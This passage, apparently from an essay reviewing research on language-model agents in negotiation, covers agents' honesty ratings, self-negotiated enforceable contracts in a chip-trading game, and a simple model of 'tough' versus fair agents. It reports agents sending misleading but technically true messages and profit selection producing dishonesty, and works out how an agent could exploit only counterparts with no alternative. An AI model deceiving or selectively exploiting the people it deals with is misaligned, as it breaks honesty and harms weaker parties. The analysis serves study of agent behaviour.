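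Informed agents also tended to send misleading messages, but these didn't get them better prices. Another language model rated the agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means misleading but technically true.

The agents in these experiments could sometimes see each other's limits but never each other's dispositions. The handicap suggests that reading a counterpart may make an agent more accommodating, as it did for Ellingsen's responsive types. The training result shows that selection for profit can produce dishonesty when the other side can't inspect an agent's disposition, but not whether that dishonesty would survive inspection.

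### Contracts instead of character

Trading partners may not need to inspect an agent's character if they can bind it to a contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, paired copies of six language models in a board game where players spend coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, a player could promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. In others, the players could first negotiate a contract that the game enforced, either as code or through a language model that read their conversation and decided what the contract covered.

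These contracts allowed better cooperation than ordinary trading did. The models had the most trouble when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Under the game's scoring, a chip worth 5 points to the stronger player could raise the weaker player's score from 0 to as much as 75. An enforceable contract lets the weaker player rely on getting the chip, but it would also enforce a deal in which the stronger player demanded most of the 75 points.

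The terms of these contracts were visible but the players' dispositions weren't, and no player did better or worse in later games because of how it had behaved. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether agents can trust each other without inspection, but little about which dispositions would spread.

### Ruthless only towards those who cannot leave

In these experiments, only the patience settings and the announced bonus indicated in advance how tough an agent would be. Otherwise, counterparts had to infer it from offers, messages and past moves. Letting counterparts read an agent's instructions could make toughness more or less profitable. Some agents that reached an impasse with a dominant counterpart might have given in had they known it would never concede, and others would have avoided that counterpart from the start.

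Whether trading partners avoid ruthless agents would depend largely on their alternatives. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, as saying that warmth may matter less if one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with coldness. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

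Suppose a proportion *c* of counterparts have no other partner available, and the rest can find a fair one at once. An agent that visibly insists on 7 gets 7 from the first group and nothing from the rest, for an average of 7*c*. A visibly fair agent gets 5 from everyone. If an owner must send the same agent to every negotiation, the tough agent earns more only when *c* is above about 71 per cent. Below that level, owners and counterparts both prefer the fair agent.

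But an agent can also demand 7 from captive counterparts and 5 from everyone else. If 40 per cent are captive, this agent averages 5.8, compared with 5 for the fair agent and 2.8 for the one that always insists on 7. Counterparts who can leave have no selfish reason to avoid it, even if they can read its instructions, because it treats them fairly. To make it unprofitable, they would have to refuse to deal with it for the sake of others, or because they might one day be captive themselves. Inspection could also help the agent decide whom to exploit, by showing it which counterparts can leave.
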